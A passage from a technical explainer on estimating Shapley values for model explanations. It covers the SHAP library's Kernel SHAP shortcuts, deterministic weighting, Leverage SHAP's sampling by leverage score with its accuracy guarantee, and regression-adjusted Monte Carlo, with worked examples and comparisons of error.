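1. It evaluates a sample of pairs.
2. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to the sampled values, reads off the trees' Fourier coefficients and selects the odd terms with the largest ones.
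3. It runs the regression on the single-feature terms and the selected terms, using one row per pair with the odd part of v as the target.

The regression uses the trees only to choose its terms. A poor choice makes the estimates less accurate, but the regression remains consistent. By default, the algorithm uses one term for every ten evaluations, including the n single-feature terms. With fewer than 10n evaluations, it skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the tree ensemble, which are not guaranteed to be consistent.

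With 10,000 evaluations, the default setting reduced the error at least sixfold compared with a regression without interaction terms, and 62-fold on one dataset. Using one term for every two evaluations caused overfitting and reduced the gain. Computing time is another drawback because it grows with the cube of the number of evaluations. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of terms when the budget is large.

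They also ran the regression with single draws, and it was less accurate than with pairs on every dataset. The worst variant combined single draws with only odd terms, because the even part of v was still in the data and the regression had no terms to fit it. But they warn that pairing is not guaranteed to be more accurate, because the regression then has half as many independent rows.

How much pairing helps also depends on the kind of model. The trees in Musco and Witter's experiments had a depth of at most four, so no interaction could involve more than four features. The four-way Fourier terms are even, so only three-way terms could cause errors once the coalitions were paired. Fumagalli and colleagues found substantial interactions of five or more features in the image and language models in their benchmark, but negligible ones in the tree-based models. Pairing may therefore improve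 plain Kernel SHAP less on a neural network than it did on trees.

The newest method of this kind, *ShapleyOG* (2026), avoids selecting interactions by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a probability distribution over functions instead of a single best fit. It restricts the process to odd functions. Each pair of evaluations determines the odd part of v exactly on its two coalitions. With paired data, leaving out the even part does not change the resulting distribution for the Shapley values.

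## The SHAP library's Kernel SHAP and its shortcuts

The SHAP library is a widely used Python package. Its KernelExplainer class runs Kernel SHAP with paired sampling and several shortcuts. Most shortcuts only affect how much the estimate varies from run to run. Two of them, keeping only the most important features and shrinking the background data, can change the values the estimate converges to.

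### Enumerating the smallest and largest coalitions

According to SHAP's documentation, the default budget is 2n + 2,048 evaluations for each prediction. A model with 11 features has 2,046 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, so the default covers them all and leaves no sampling error. With 12 features, it covers about half.

Olsen and Jullum (2025), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, describe how version 0.46 of the library chooses coalitions when the budget is too small to evaluate them all. The library starts with coalitions of sizes 1 and n−1. If random draws with the available budget would produce each of these coalitions at least once on average, it evaluates all of them and gives them their exact kernel weights. It then applies the same test to sizes 2 and n−2 with the remaining budget, and continues until a pair of sizes fails. It uses the remaining evaluations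 on random draws from the remaining sizes, and scales the weights of these draws to add up to the unused kernel weight.

With ten features, the library enumerates the 20 coalitions of sizes 1 and 9 once the budget reaches 51, and the 90 coalitions of sizes 2 and 8 once it reaches 268. A budget of 110 could cover all four sizes but would leave no evaluations for sizes 3 to 7, which carry 39% of the kernel's weight. Olsen and Jullum tried enumerating each size as soon as the budget allowed. This worked well when no evaluations were left over for sampling, but gave erratic results otherwise.

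Enumeration lowers the variance because the regression no longer depends on which of the small and large coalitions are sampled. The effect can be considerable even with many features. For a model with 20 features, the default budget covers all coalitions of sizes 1, 2, 18 and 19, which are only 420 of about a million coalitions but carry 45% of the kernel's weight. Enumeration doesn't change the quantity being estimated. Some bias remains because the regression still inverts a matrix that depends on the sampled coalitions. This bias disappears once the budget covers every coalition.

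### The unpaired middle size

The library pairs each coalition it draws with its complement and evaluates both, except when the two are the same size (n/2, for even n). Olsen and Jullum could not tell whether this exception was a design choice or an oversight. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), which run to version 0.52.0 of May 2026, list no later change to the pairing.

The exception matters in the loan game, where the middle size consists of the six two-feature coalitions. With a budget of 12 evaluations, not counting the empty and full coalitions, the library evaluates all eight coalitions of sizes 1 and 3 and draws four of the six middle ones. If those four share the remaining weight equally, the squared error, summed over the features, averages 2.43 across the fifteen possible sets of four. Only three of these sets consist of two complementary pairs, and for those the error is 0.29. Drawing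 the middle coalitions in complementary pairs would therefore cut the average error by a factor of about eight without any extra evaluations.

### Random weights and deterministic ones

The library draws coalitions with replacement, evaluates each distinct coalition once, and weights it by the number of times it was drawn. Two coalitions of the same size should get the same weight, but if one is drawn three times and the other once, the first gets three times the weight.

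Suppose the four middle coalitions in the loan game are {1,2}, {3,4}, {1,3} and {2,4}. With equal weights, the estimates are 7.89, 7.25, 2.25 and 1.61, compared with the true values 8, 7, 2 and 2. If {1,3} is drawn three times and the others once each, the estimates become 7.25, 7.75, 1.75 and 2.25, and the squared error rises from 0.29 to 1.25. Both cases use the same evaluations, so the extra error comes entirely from the weights.

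Olsen and Jullum remove this source of variance by replacing each count with its expected value, given that the coalition came up at all. If one draw produces a particular coalition with probability p, then after L independent draws this expected count is

Lp / (1 − (1−p)^L)

The denominator is the probability that the coalition appears in the sample. For paired draws it becomes 1 − (1−2p)^(L/2), because there are half as many draws and drawing either member of a pair adds both to the sample. Coalitions of the same size now always have the same weight.

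Using the kernel weights themselves would count the higher probability of some coalitions twice. After ten single draws in the loan game, a given one-feature coalition has a 61% chance of being in the sample, and a given two-feature coalition has a 37% chance. One-feature coalitions are therefore over-represented before any weighting, and the kernel would also give each of them twice the weight of a two-feature coalition. The corrected weights are 1.48 and 1.22, a ratio of 1.2 instead of 2. As the number of draws grows, the ratio approaches 2, because nearly every coalition is then in the sample. Olsen and Jullum found that uncorrected kernel weights performed poorly unless the sample included almost all the coalitions.

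### How many evaluations the new weights save

Olsen and Jullum, who first posted their paper as *Improving the Sampling Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), tested the weights in three experiments:

- A boosted-tree model with 10 features and interactions of up to four features in the simulated data. They explained 1,000 predictions and repeated each sampling method 500 times.
- A linear model with 20 features, 250 predictions and 150 repetitions.
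- A random forest that predicts the quality of red wine from 11 features, with 99 predictions and 500 repetitions.

The two simulations varied the correlation between features from 0 to 0.9. All three experiments used the conditional value function, which draws replacement values that fit the features present. Under this definition, even a linear model has interactions when its features are correlated. The error was the average absolute difference between the estimates and the Shapley values calculated from all the coalitions.

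Their best method combined the library's enumeration, pairing at every size and the deterministic weights. It reached the same error with 5% to 50% fewer coalitions than the library's method, 25% to 50% fewer than plain paired sampling and 50% to 95% fewer than single draws. In the ten-feature experiment with a correlation of 0.2, for example, it was as accurate with 250 coalitions as the library's method was with 500.

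The wine data have 11 features, so there is no middle size and the library already pairs everything. The clear drop in error there therefore came from the deterministic weights alone. In the simulations, which had even numbers of features, pairing the middle size also helped on its own. The error dropped abruptly whenever the budget became large enough to enumerate another size, so Olsen and Jullum recommend choosing a budget just above one of these thresholds.

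These savings apply to users who set their own budget. For models with 10 or 11 features, the library's default budget already covers every coalition, so the weights make no difference. A smaller budget still makes sense for conditional value functions, where each evaluation can require fitting a separate model. The comparison also gave every method the same number of distinct coalitions, whereas the library may evaluate fewer than the user requested because it stops after four times as many draws as it has evaluations left. Olsen and Jullum have no proof that their weights are the best possible, and their largest test had 20 features.

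### Keeping only ten features

After evaluating the coalitions, the library can select features before it calculates the attributions. It does this with a debiased lasso, as in Lundberg and Lee's experiments. An L1 penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the library then fits the remaining features without the penalty.

Since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025, the library has kept ten features by default. The previous default selected features only when the budget covered less than 20% of the coalitions, and it chose how many to keep using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which balances fit against the number of features. The change had long been planned, as a tutorial by Contextual AI, an explanation toolkit, shows a library warning announcing it for version 0.29.

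Selection lowers the variance because the regression has fewer coefficients to estimate. It works well if most features are irrelevant, as in Lundberg and Lee's tree that used 3 of its 100 inputs. Otherwise it adds bias, because the attributions must still sum to Δ and the points of the dropped features go to the ones that remain.

In the loan game, if we keep only features 1 and 2 and evaluate every coalition, the attributions are 10, 9, 0 and 0. The 4 points that belong to features 3 and 4 are split equally between features 1 and 2, because the error of the full regression, 13.5 + ‖β − φ‖²/n, is smallest when the kept features get equal shares of the missing points. If we keep three features instead, one of features 3 and 4 gets 2.67 points and the other gets none. Features 3 and 4 are interchangeable, so this result violates the symmetry axiom.

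A larger budget does not remove this bias if the number of selected features stays fixed. For a model with 11 features, the default budget is large enough for an exact answer, but the default selection then sets one of the 11 attributions to zero. Users who want Shapley values for all the features can avoid this by setting the number of selected features to n.

### A smaller background

With 100 features, the default budget is 2,248 coalitions. The model runs once per background row for each coalition, so a background of 891 rows requires about two million runs for one explanation. Contextual AI's tutorial used a background of that size, taken from Titanic passenger data, and triggered the library's warning about slow run times.

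The warning recommends k-means clustering, which replaces the rows with K cluster centres, each weighted by the number of rows it represents. SHAP's documentation suggests k-means or a single reference value for larger problems and the whole training set for small ones.

Replacing background rows with averages leaves v unchanged if the model is linear, but generally changes it otherwise. Suppose a model squares its only input and the background values are 0, 5 and 10. The average output is (0 + 25 + 100)/3 ≈ 41.7, but a single cluster centre at 5 gives 25. The clustered version therefore has a different v(no features) and a different total to divide among the features. Evaluating more coalitions doesn't correct this error, because it brings the estimate closer to the Shapley values of the clustered version.

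Using a random subset of the rows causes a different kind of error. Shapley values are averages over the rows, so the result is right on average over all possible subsets, but the error from any particular subset stays the same however many coalitions the program evaluates. For large backgrounds, the documentation suggests the library's SamplingExplainer, which extends Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method of sampling marginal contributions.

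The library also has a logit option, which deliberately changes v to explain the log-odds of a predicted probability instead of the probability itself. This gives different attributions because the log-odds are not a linear function of the probability.

### The library against plain paired sampling

Musco and Witter compared the library to plain Kernel SHAP with pairs, using 10n evaluations. Despite its refinements, the library was less accurate on several datasets. The table gives relative mean squared errors, as in their test of pairing. The last column is a rough prediction explained below.

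| Dataset | Features | Plain pairs | Library | Predicted for the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 0.000688 | 0.00301 | 0.0049 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.00376 | 0.00791 | 0.0099 |
| Adult | 12 | 0.00635 | 0.0104 | 0.0112 |
| Correlated | 60 | 0.0105 | 0.0117 | 0.0111 |
| Independent | 60 | 0.00425 | 0.00507 | 0.0046 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.00772 | 0.00713 | 0.0077 |
| Communities | 101 | 0.0257 | 0.0231 | 0.0257 |

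On an eighth dataset, with four features, the budget covered all 16 coalitions. The library's error was about 5 × 10⁻⁹, while plain paired sampling still had an error of 0.00185 because it drew some coalitions more than once.

The unpaired middle size is the most likely explanation for the other results, though this is a conjecture. In the table, the library has a higher error on all five datasets with an even number of features and a slightly lower error on the two with an odd number. The gap also shrinks as n grows, and so does the middle size's share of the kernel's weight, which falls from 9.6% with 8 features to 0.7% with 60.

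We can check whether the effect is large enough. In large samples, the variance of Kernel SHAP is a sum with one term for each of the n − 1 coalition sizes. If these terms are equal and only the middle size is unpaired, the error should be 1/(n − 1) of the error with single draws plus (n − 2)/(n − 1) of the error with pairs. For California, the error was 0.0300 with single draws and 0.000688 with pairs, so the predicted error is 0.0300/7 + 0.000688 × 6/7 = 0.0049. The measured error is lower, perhaps because the calculation ignores enumeration. For Adult and the two datasets with 60 features, the prediction is within about 10% of the measured error.

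Other explanations fit less well. Random weights cannot explain the gap, because plain paired sampling also counts repeated draws. L1 selection may have contributed on Diabetes and Adult, but not on California under either default. The new default keeps ten features, and California has only eight. The old default would not have selected features, because 80 evaluations cover 31% of the coalitions.

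Enumeration gives the library little advantage on Communities, the largest problem, which has 101 features. Enumerating even the smallest and largest coalitions there takes a budget of 1,038, but Musco and Witter used only 1,010. The library was therefore doing almost the same thing as plain paired sampling, and the 10% difference between them is probably noise. On small problems with an even number of features, however, the library is a weak baseline. Some of Leverage SHAP's advantage over it on those problems probably comes from pairing coalitions of the middle size, which the library does not do.

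## Leverage SHAP: sampling every coalition size equally often

Leverage SHAP keeps Kernel SHAP's regression and paired sampling but changes how often it draws each coalition. Kernel SHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their kernel weights, which is a rule of thumb. Musco and Witter draw them in proportion to their leverage scores, a standard measure of how much one data point can influence a regression. Sampling this way let them prove how many evaluations are enough for an accurate fit. In their experiments, the error was about half that of the SHAP library's version of Kernel SHAP.

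### Leverage scores

Suppose we fit a line to twenty points, nineteen of them close together and one far to the right. Removing one of the nineteen hardly changes the line, but removing the far point can change its slope a lot, so the far point has high leverage. Leverage depends on a point's horizontal position, not its height. For Shapley values, we can therefore calculate the leverage scores without evaluating v.

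The leverage score of a row a of the regression matrix A is

ℓ = a (A′A)⁺ a′

Musco and Witter also give an equivalent definition that is easier to interpret. Any vector of coefficients x produces a prediction ax for each row, and ‖Ax‖² is the sum of the squared predictions. A row's score ℓ is the largest share of this sum that any x can put on that row. If a row has a score of 1, some x produces a nonzero prediction only for that row, and a sample without the row contains no information about that x. The scores of all the rows sum to n − 1, the number of coefficients that are free to vary under the efficiency constraint.

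A sampled regression gives nearly the same fit as the full one if the sample gives nearly the right value of ‖Ax‖² for every x. Drawing each row a with probability p and averaging (ax)²/p over the draws gives an estimate of ‖Ax‖². By the definition of ℓ, each term in this average is at most ℓ/p times the true value. If p is proportional to ℓ, this limit is n − 1 for every row, so no single draw can dominate a large sample.

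With other probabilities, the limit is higher for some rows. For 100 features, the limit is 99 under leverage score sampling. If all coalitions were equally likely, it would be about 10²⁸ for a coalition of one feature, because the program would almost never draw such a coalition. Under Kernel SHAP's probabilities, the highest limit is 259, for coalitions of 50 features. Kernel SHAP's rule of thumb is therefore quite close to leverage score sampling, which helps to explain why Kernel SHAP works well.

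Ma, Mahoney and Yu (2013) point out in *A Statistical Perspective on Algorithmic Leveraging* that computing leverage scores exactly by the obvious method takes as long as solving the full regression. For Shapley values, A has 2^n − 2 rows, so sampling by leverage score is practical only because the scores have a simple formula.

### The formula for coalitions

The row of A for a coalition of size s is √w(s) u′, where u = z − (s/n)1. Since A′A = P/n, its inverse on vectors that sum to zero is multiplication by n, and the score becomes

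ℓ = n w(s) ‖u‖²

The squared length of u is s(n−s)/n and the kernel weight w(s) is 1/(C(n,s) s (n−s)), so both n and s(n−s) cancel:

ℓ = 1/C(n,s)

In the loan game, the score is 1/4 for coalitions of one or three features and 1/6 for pairs. The scores of all coalitions of a given size sum to 1, so each size should be drawn equally often. To draw a coalition, a program picks a size from 1 to n − 1 uniformly at random and then picks a random coalition of that size.

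Musco and Witter call the result intuitive in retrospect, because the original formula for the Shapley value also gives every coalition size equal weight. The kernel weight measures only how much an error on a coalition counts in the regression. A coalition's influence also depends on the length of its row, which is greatest for the middle sizes, and Kernel SHAP's sampling rule doesn't take that length into account.

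With four features, the two sampling rules are almost the same. Kernel SHAP draws sizes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11, and Leverage SHAP draws each with probability 1/3. With 100 features, sizes 1 and 99 together make up about 20% of Kernel SHAP's draws and 2% of Leverage SHAP's. The 21 sizes from 40 to 60 make up 8% of Kernel SHAP's draws and 21% of Leverage SHAP's.

The formula for leverage scores applies only to regressions with one coefficient per feature. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli and colleagues report that no closed form is known for regressions with interaction terms. They computed the scores for those regressions directly and found them so similar to the formula's that they recommend using the formula there too.

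### The algorithm

Leverage SHAP draws coalitions in complementary pairs and never draws the same pair twice. For a budget of m evaluations, it works as follows:

1. Evaluate v on the empty and the full coalition, which leaves m − 2 evaluations.
2. Find the number c for which the sum of min(C(n,s), 2c) over all sizes s from 1 to n − 1 equals m − 2.
3. Include each complementary pair with probability min(1, 2c/C(n,s)), independently of the others, and evaluate v on both members.
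4. Give each included coalition the weight w(s) divided by its probability of inclusion.
5. Solve the weighted regression for adjustments that sum to zero, and add the equal split Δ/n to each.

The constant c controls the sample size. Each coalition size contributes 2c coalitions on average, or all its coalitions if it has fewer than 2c. With 8 features and 80 evaluations, 2c is 12.4, so the sample includes all 16 coalitions of sizes 1 and 7 and, on average, 44% of those of size 2 and 18% of those of size 4. Once m reaches 2^n, the sample contains every coalition and the answer is exact.

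Making a separate random choice for every pair in step 3 would take far too long. All coalitions of one size have the same probability, so for each size the program instead draws the number to include from a binomial distribution and then picks that many at random. The total number of evaluations therefore varies slightly from run to run but stays close to m.

For the loan game with ten evaluations, 2c is 8/3. Each pair of a one-feature and a three-feature coalition has a 2/3 chance of being sampled, and each pair of two-feature coalitions has a 4/9 chance, so the sample contains four of the seven pairs on average. The weights are (1/12)/(2/3) = 1/8 for sizes 1 and 3 and (1/24)/(4/9) = 3/32 for size 2.

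Suppose the sample consists of {2}, {3}, {4} and {1,2}, each with its complement. The best fits to the individual pairs are 8 points for feature 2, 3 points each for features 3 and 4, and 16 points for features 1 and 2 together. These can't all hold, because 3 + 3 + 16 is 22 and only 19 points are available. The weighted regression gives 6.8, 8, 2.1 and 2.1 for features 1 to 4, compared with the true values 8, 7, 2 and 2.

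### Why some bias remains

Dividing by the probability of inclusion corrects for the way the sample was chosen, so for any fixed coefficients, the weighted squared error over the sample equals, on average, the full regression's error. Without the correction, the regression would converge to the wrong values as the sample grew. But the coefficients that minimise a particular sample's error are still biased, because the regression inverts a matrix that comes from the same draws as the target.

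But the bias should be smaller than Kernel SHAP's. In the two-point example, drawing the point at x = 2 with probability 4/5 and the other with probability 1/5 removed the bias of a one-point fit. These probabilities are the points' leverage scores. With reweighting, every draw adds x²/p = 5 to the denominator of the slope, so the denominator depends only on the number of draws, and the slope is unbiased for any number of them.

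With several coefficients, the reweighted rows all have the same length but point in different directions, so the matrix still varies between samples, though less. Kernel SHAP's bias has a part of order 1/m that depends on how ℓ/p varies between coalitions. Under leverage score sampling, ℓ/p is always n − 1, so this part cancels when draws are independent, leaving a bias of order 1/m². In the loan game, independent leverage score sampling therefore removes the −0.46/m bias that Kernel SHAP has for feature 1. Drawing without replacement makes the cancellation inexact, but the effect is small when the sample covers a small fraction of the coalitions of each size.

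Drawing coalitions jointly could remove the remaining bias, as it could for Kernel SHAP. *Leveraged volume sampling for linear regression* (Dereziński, Warmuth and Hsu, 2018) combines joint drawing with leverage scores. Its accuracy guarantee requires a sample of the same order of size as independent leverage score sampling does. In the paper's experiments, the joint method was also considerably more accurate, especially for small samples. Once the leverage scores are known, the time to draw a sample doesn't depend on the number of rows, so the method should be feasible for Shapley values, but Leverage SHAP does not use it.

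### When the new probabilities reduce the variance

Ma and colleagues derived the large-sample variance of a reweighted regression for any sampling probabilities. In their formula, each row contributes its squared residual divided by its probability. For independent single draws of coalitions, summing over the features gives, for Leverage SHAP,

m × total variance ≈ n(n−1) Σ avgₛ(e²)/(s(n−s))

Kernel SHAP's variance formula has the constant 2H where Leverage SHAP's has n(n−1)/(s(n−s)). In the loan game, the mean squared residuals for coalitions of size 1, 2 and 3 are 7, 20.67 and 18. Leverage SHAP multiplies them by 4, 3 and 4, for a total variance of 162/m, and Kernel SHAP multiplies each by 11/3, for 167/m. With paired sampling, both variances fall to about 18/m.

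The difference is larger with more features. For 100 features, the chances of drawing a given size and the multipliers are:

| Coalition size | Chance, Kernel SHAP | Chance, Leverage SHAP | Multiplier, Kernel SHAP | Multiplier, Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 99 | 9.8% | 1.0% | 10.4 | 100 |
| 5 or 95 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 10.4 | 20.8 |
| 10 or 90 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| 25 or 75 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 10.4 | 5.3 |
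| 50 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 10.4 | 4.0 |

With 100 features, Leverage SHAP has the lower multiplier for coalition sizes 11 to 89 and a much higher one at the extremes. The two methods have the same average multiplier across all sizes. Leverage SHAP is therefore more accurate if middle-sized coalitions have the largest residuals, and its maximum gain is a factor of 2.6.

Large residuals on mid-sized coalitions seem likely for most models. The linear function must match v on the empty and the full coalition, so it often fits well on coalitions that differ from one of these by only a few features. But if a score rises by 19 points only when all the features are present, the residuals keep growing until the last feature is added. With 100 features, Leverage SHAP's variance for such a score is 22% higher than Kernel SHAP's.

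Ma and colleagues similarly found that, for regression in general, neither leverage score sampling nor sampling with equal probabilities always has the lower variance. In the two-point example, leverage score sampling removes the bias of the slope but gives a variance of 0.16/m, while equal probabilities give about 0.10/m in large samples. The argument for leverage scores is that they limit the worst-case error.

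### The accuracy guarantee

Musco and Witter's main theorem concerns the weighted squared error over all the coalitions, which the exact Shapley values minimise. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. If the expected number of evaluations is of order

n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, Leverage SHAP's coefficients have an error of at most 1 + ε times the minimum. They also satisfy the efficiency constraint. For a fixed δ, the number of evaluations is of order n log n + n/ε. In the loan game the minimum error is 13.5, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows an error of up to 14.85.

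The proof has two steps, one for each term. As with Kernel SHAP, the error of the estimate is M̂⁺ḡ, where M̂ is now computed from the reweighted rows and ḡ is the average of the products of those rows with their residuals.

The first step shows that M̂ is close to its long-run average M. The inverse of M̂ then can't be much larger than the inverse of M, so it can't greatly magnify the error in ḡ. Leverage scores limit how much each draw contributes to M̂, which lets a concentration inequality for random matrices bound the difference between M̂ and M in all directions at once. This step needs n log(n/δ) evaluations.

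The second step is to show that ḡ is small. The weighted residuals cancel exactly over all coalitions, so ḡ averages zero and its mean square falls in proportion to 1/m. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ, and this gives a bound for a single run. If M̂⁺ is at most twice M⁺ and the draws are single and independent, the excess error is at most 4(n−1)/(mδ) times the minimum, and this factor is below ε once m is of order n/(εδ). Both steps are standard in the theory of sampled regressions. Musco and Witter adapted them to sampling in pairs, which adds two dependent rows at a time.

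The sum in Leverage SHAP's variance formula is the minimum weighted squared error (13.5 in the loan game, and 12 × 13.5 = 162), so in large samples the average excess error is about (n−1)/m times that minimum. With 100 features and 1,000 single draws, the regression's error is typically about 10% above the minimum. The bound in the proof is very conservative, since for a 99% guarantee it would allow an excess of 40 times the minimum.

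More complicated sampling methods need only order n/ε evaluations, which is the best possible in the worst case. But Musco and Witter say it isn't clear how to run them efficiently on a matrix with exponentially many rows. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli and colleagues extend Leverage SHAP's guarantee to regressions with interaction terms, with the number of terms replacing n. Their result covers sampling with or without replacement and with or without pairs.

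### From regression error to attributions

Users care about the attributions, not the regression's error. The excess error is 1/n times the squared distance between the estimated attributions and the Shapley values φ. If the excess is at most ε times the minimum error, the squared distance is at most nε times the minimum error. In the loan game, this bound is 54ε.

Musco and Witter express the result relative to the size of the Shapley values. They define

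γ = ‖Aφ − b‖² / ‖Aφ‖²

The numerator is the minimum error, the part of v that the best linear function misses. The denominator is the part that it captures beyond the equal split. Their corollary then says

‖φ̃ − φ‖² ≤ ε γ ‖φ‖²

where φ̃ is the estimate. If v is additive, γ is zero and the estimate is exact. In the loan game γ is 13.5/7.69 = 1.76, because the interactions are large compared with the differences between the features' attributions.

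The corollary can be much looser than the bound it comes from. In the loan game it gives 212ε instead of 54ε, because it uses the full length of φ rather than its distance from the equal split. If all the Shapley values are equal, Aφ is zero and γ is infinite, so the corollary gives no finite bound, while the original bound still holds.

Musco and Witter found that the error of every regression-based method they tested grew with γ, as the variance formula predicts for Leverage SHAP. On their four largest datasets, Leverage SHAP without pairing had relative errors of 0.016 to 0.067 at 10n evaluations. By the same formula, these errors correspond to values of γ between roughly 0.2 and 0.7.

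### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem gives the required sample size only up to a constant factor, so a user can't calculate from it how many coalitions to sample. The accuracy of the attributions also depends on γ, which is unknown without evaluating every coalition. To judge how accurate a particular explanation is, a user still needs an estimate of its variance.

The guarantee covers the total error over all features. In the loan game, a squared error of 1 could mean that feature 4 gets 1 or 3 points instead of 2, and the order of features with similar attributions may be wrong. Musco and Witter explain that guaranteeing a small error relative to the true Shapley values for every v is NP-hard, as is calculating the values exactly, so some dependence on v, such as the factor γ, is hard to avoid.

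Musco and Witter knew of no such guarantee for Kernel SHAP when they wrote their paper, but *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* has since proved finite-sample bounds for it.

The proof also does not cover the released code exactly. It assumes that the number of coalitions of each size is random, as in step 3, but the code behind the published experiments fixes each number at its expected value. This keeps the number of evaluations constant but makes the choices dependent. Musco and Witter believe that the guarantee still holds and leave the proof to future work. The Python package shapiq, which has its own implementation, also fixes the counts by default, with the random version as an option. Fixing them is unlikely to hurt accuracy. In the loan game with single draws, it would reduce the large-sample variance from 162/m to 157/m.

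### Experiments on eight datasets

Musco and Witter compared Leverage SHAP with Kernel SHAP and the SHAP library on eight datasets with 4 to 101 features. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on each, because Tree SHAP, a fast algorithm for trees, calculates exact Shapley values even with 101 features. They gave every method between 5n and 160n evaluations and repeated each test 100 times.

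The table uses the mean squared errors at 10n evaluations from the revised version of their paper. It divides Leverage SHAP's error separately by the library's error and by the error of plain Kernel SHAP with pairs.

| Dataset | Features | Error relative to the library | Error relative to Kernel SHAP with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Adult | 12 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
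| Correlated | 60 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Independent | 60 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Communities | 101 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The average ratio to the library is 0.45. The table leaves out the four-feature dataset, where both methods were exact up to rounding. The error ratios in Musco and Witter's own table range from 0.05 to 0.75. They also found Leverage SHAP consistently more accurate than Permutation SHAP, which adds features in random orders.

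Leverage SHAP's large advantage over the library on California probably comes more from the library's unpaired middle size than from leverage scores. Its advantage over Kernel SHAP with pairs is much more uniform, with ratios between 0.54 and 0.66 on every dataset except California. California is probably an exception because 80 evaluations cover almost a third of its coalitions, so avoiding repeated draws helps a lot. NHANES and Communities have no middle size, so they give the fairest comparison with the library. Leverage SHAP's error is 29% lower on NHANES and 40% lower on Communities.

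These gains agree with the variance formulas, by which changing the sampling probabilities can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 2.4 to 2.6 for the four datasets with 60 or more features. The measured improvements over Kernel SHAP with pairs are factors of 1.5 to 1.9. This suggests that the residuals of these models are larger for middle-sized coalitions. But all the models were tree ensembles, so the experiments do not show whether the same is true of neural networks.

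### Noisy evaluations

Averaging over only some of the background rows gives a noisy value of v(S), so Musco and Witter also tested the methods with noisy values. The conference version of their paper described Leverage SHAP's improvement over Kernel SHAP as especially substantial in this setting. In the revised tests, however, the advantage fades as the noise increases.

This is because independent noise of equal size adds the same amount to the variance of both methods, as it does in the comparison with unbiased Kernel SHAP. Pairing does not change this amount. With a noise variance of 1,000 in the loan game, the total variance for single draws would be 11,162/m for Leverage SHAP and 11,167/m for Kernel SHAP.

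When noise in the evaluations dominates, choosing better coalitions helps little, and a larger background sample for each evaluation may help more. When the evaluations are accurate, Leverage SHAP is limited mainly because it fits only a linear function. Witter and colleagues address this with regression-adjusted Monte Carlo, which can subtract a more flexible function, although its linear version uses Leverage SHAP when estimating Shapley values.

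## Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo: unbiased estimates with low variance

Unbiased Kernel SHAP is right on average but has high variance, while Leverage SHAP has low variance and a small bias. Witter and colleagues propose Regression MSR, which is unbiased and has low variance. It fits a function to the sampled evaluations, takes that function's Shapley values as a first estimate, and uses Monte Carlo sampling only to correct the fit's errors. The fitted function can be an ensemble of decision trees instead of a linear function. With trees, the average error over eight datasets was 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's.

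### Maximum sample reuse

MSR stands for maximum sample reuse, the Monte Carlo estimator that supplies the correction. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, credit the name to Wang and Jia, who used the idea for Banzhaf values in 2023. The estimator uses a rearranged Shapley formula, in which feature i's Shapley value is a weighted average of v over the coalitions that contain i, minus a weighted average over the coalitions that do not. Each coalition either contains a given feature or does not, so one evaluation of v contributes to all n estimates.

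Let D(S) be the probability of drawing coalition S. With m draws, the estimate is

φ̃ᵢ = (1/m) Σ cᵢ(S) v(S) / D(S)

where cᵢ(S) is the coalition's multiplier in the Shapley formula, 1/(n C(n−1, s−1)) if S contains i and −1/(n C(n−1, s)) if it does not. The estimate is unbiased because a draw produces S with probability D(S), which cancels the division by D(S). The average of one term is therefore the sum of cᵢ(S) v(S) over all coalitions, which is φᵢ. If the draws follow the Shapley kernel and the program handles the empty and full coalitions separately, this is unbiased Kernel SHAP.

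The variance of one draw is Σ cᵢ(S)² v(S)² / D(S) − φᵢ², so it depends on the square of v(S), even for a feature that hardly matters. In the loan game, one marginal contribution of feature 3 has a variance of 8. One MSR draw for the same feature, with the three middle sizes equally likely, has a variance of about 8,700 because every score is at least 50. Using each evaluation four times does not offset this difference in variance.

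SVARM, the algorithm of Kolpaczki and colleagues, estimates the two averages separately, dividing each sum by the number of draws in it, so a constant added to v cancels. The estimator is unbiased, but differences between coalition values still add to its variance.

### Subtracting a fitted function

By additivity, the Shapley values of v are those of any function f plus those of v − f. If the Shapley values of f are easy to calculate, only the second part needs sampling:

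φ̃ᵢ = φᵢ(f) + (1/m) Σ cᵢ(S) [v(S) − f(S)] / D(S)

For a fixed f, this estimate is unbiased no matter how badly f fits v. The fit affects only the variance, which depends on the squared residuals [v(S) − f(S)]² instead of v(S)².

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* identifies this as a version of the difference estimator from survey sampling. For the two households with incomes of 50 and 56 and visiting probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate had a mean squared error of 736. Suppose we also know last year's incomes, which were 49 and 54. Their mean is 51.5, so we only need to estimate the average increase. A visit to the first household gives 51.5 + (1 ÷ 1/4)/2 = 53.5, and a visit to the second gives 51.5 + (2 ÷ 3/4)/2 = 52.83. The estimate still averages 53, the true mean, but its mean squared error falls to 0.08.

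The next table does the same for the loan game. The program evaluates the empty and full coalitions separately and draws the other sizes with equal probability. The third column shows the estimates for features 1 to 4 if {1,2} is the only coalition drawn, and the last two columns show m times the total variance.

| Function subtracted | Its Shapley values | Estimate from {1,2} alone | Single draws | Pairs |
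|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 99.25, 99.25, −89.75, −89.75 | 34,649 | 388 |
| v(no features) = 50 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 24.25, 24.25, −14.75, −14.75 | 599 | 388 |
| Exact linear fit | 8, 7, 2, 2 | 5, 4, 5, 5 | 162 | 18 |
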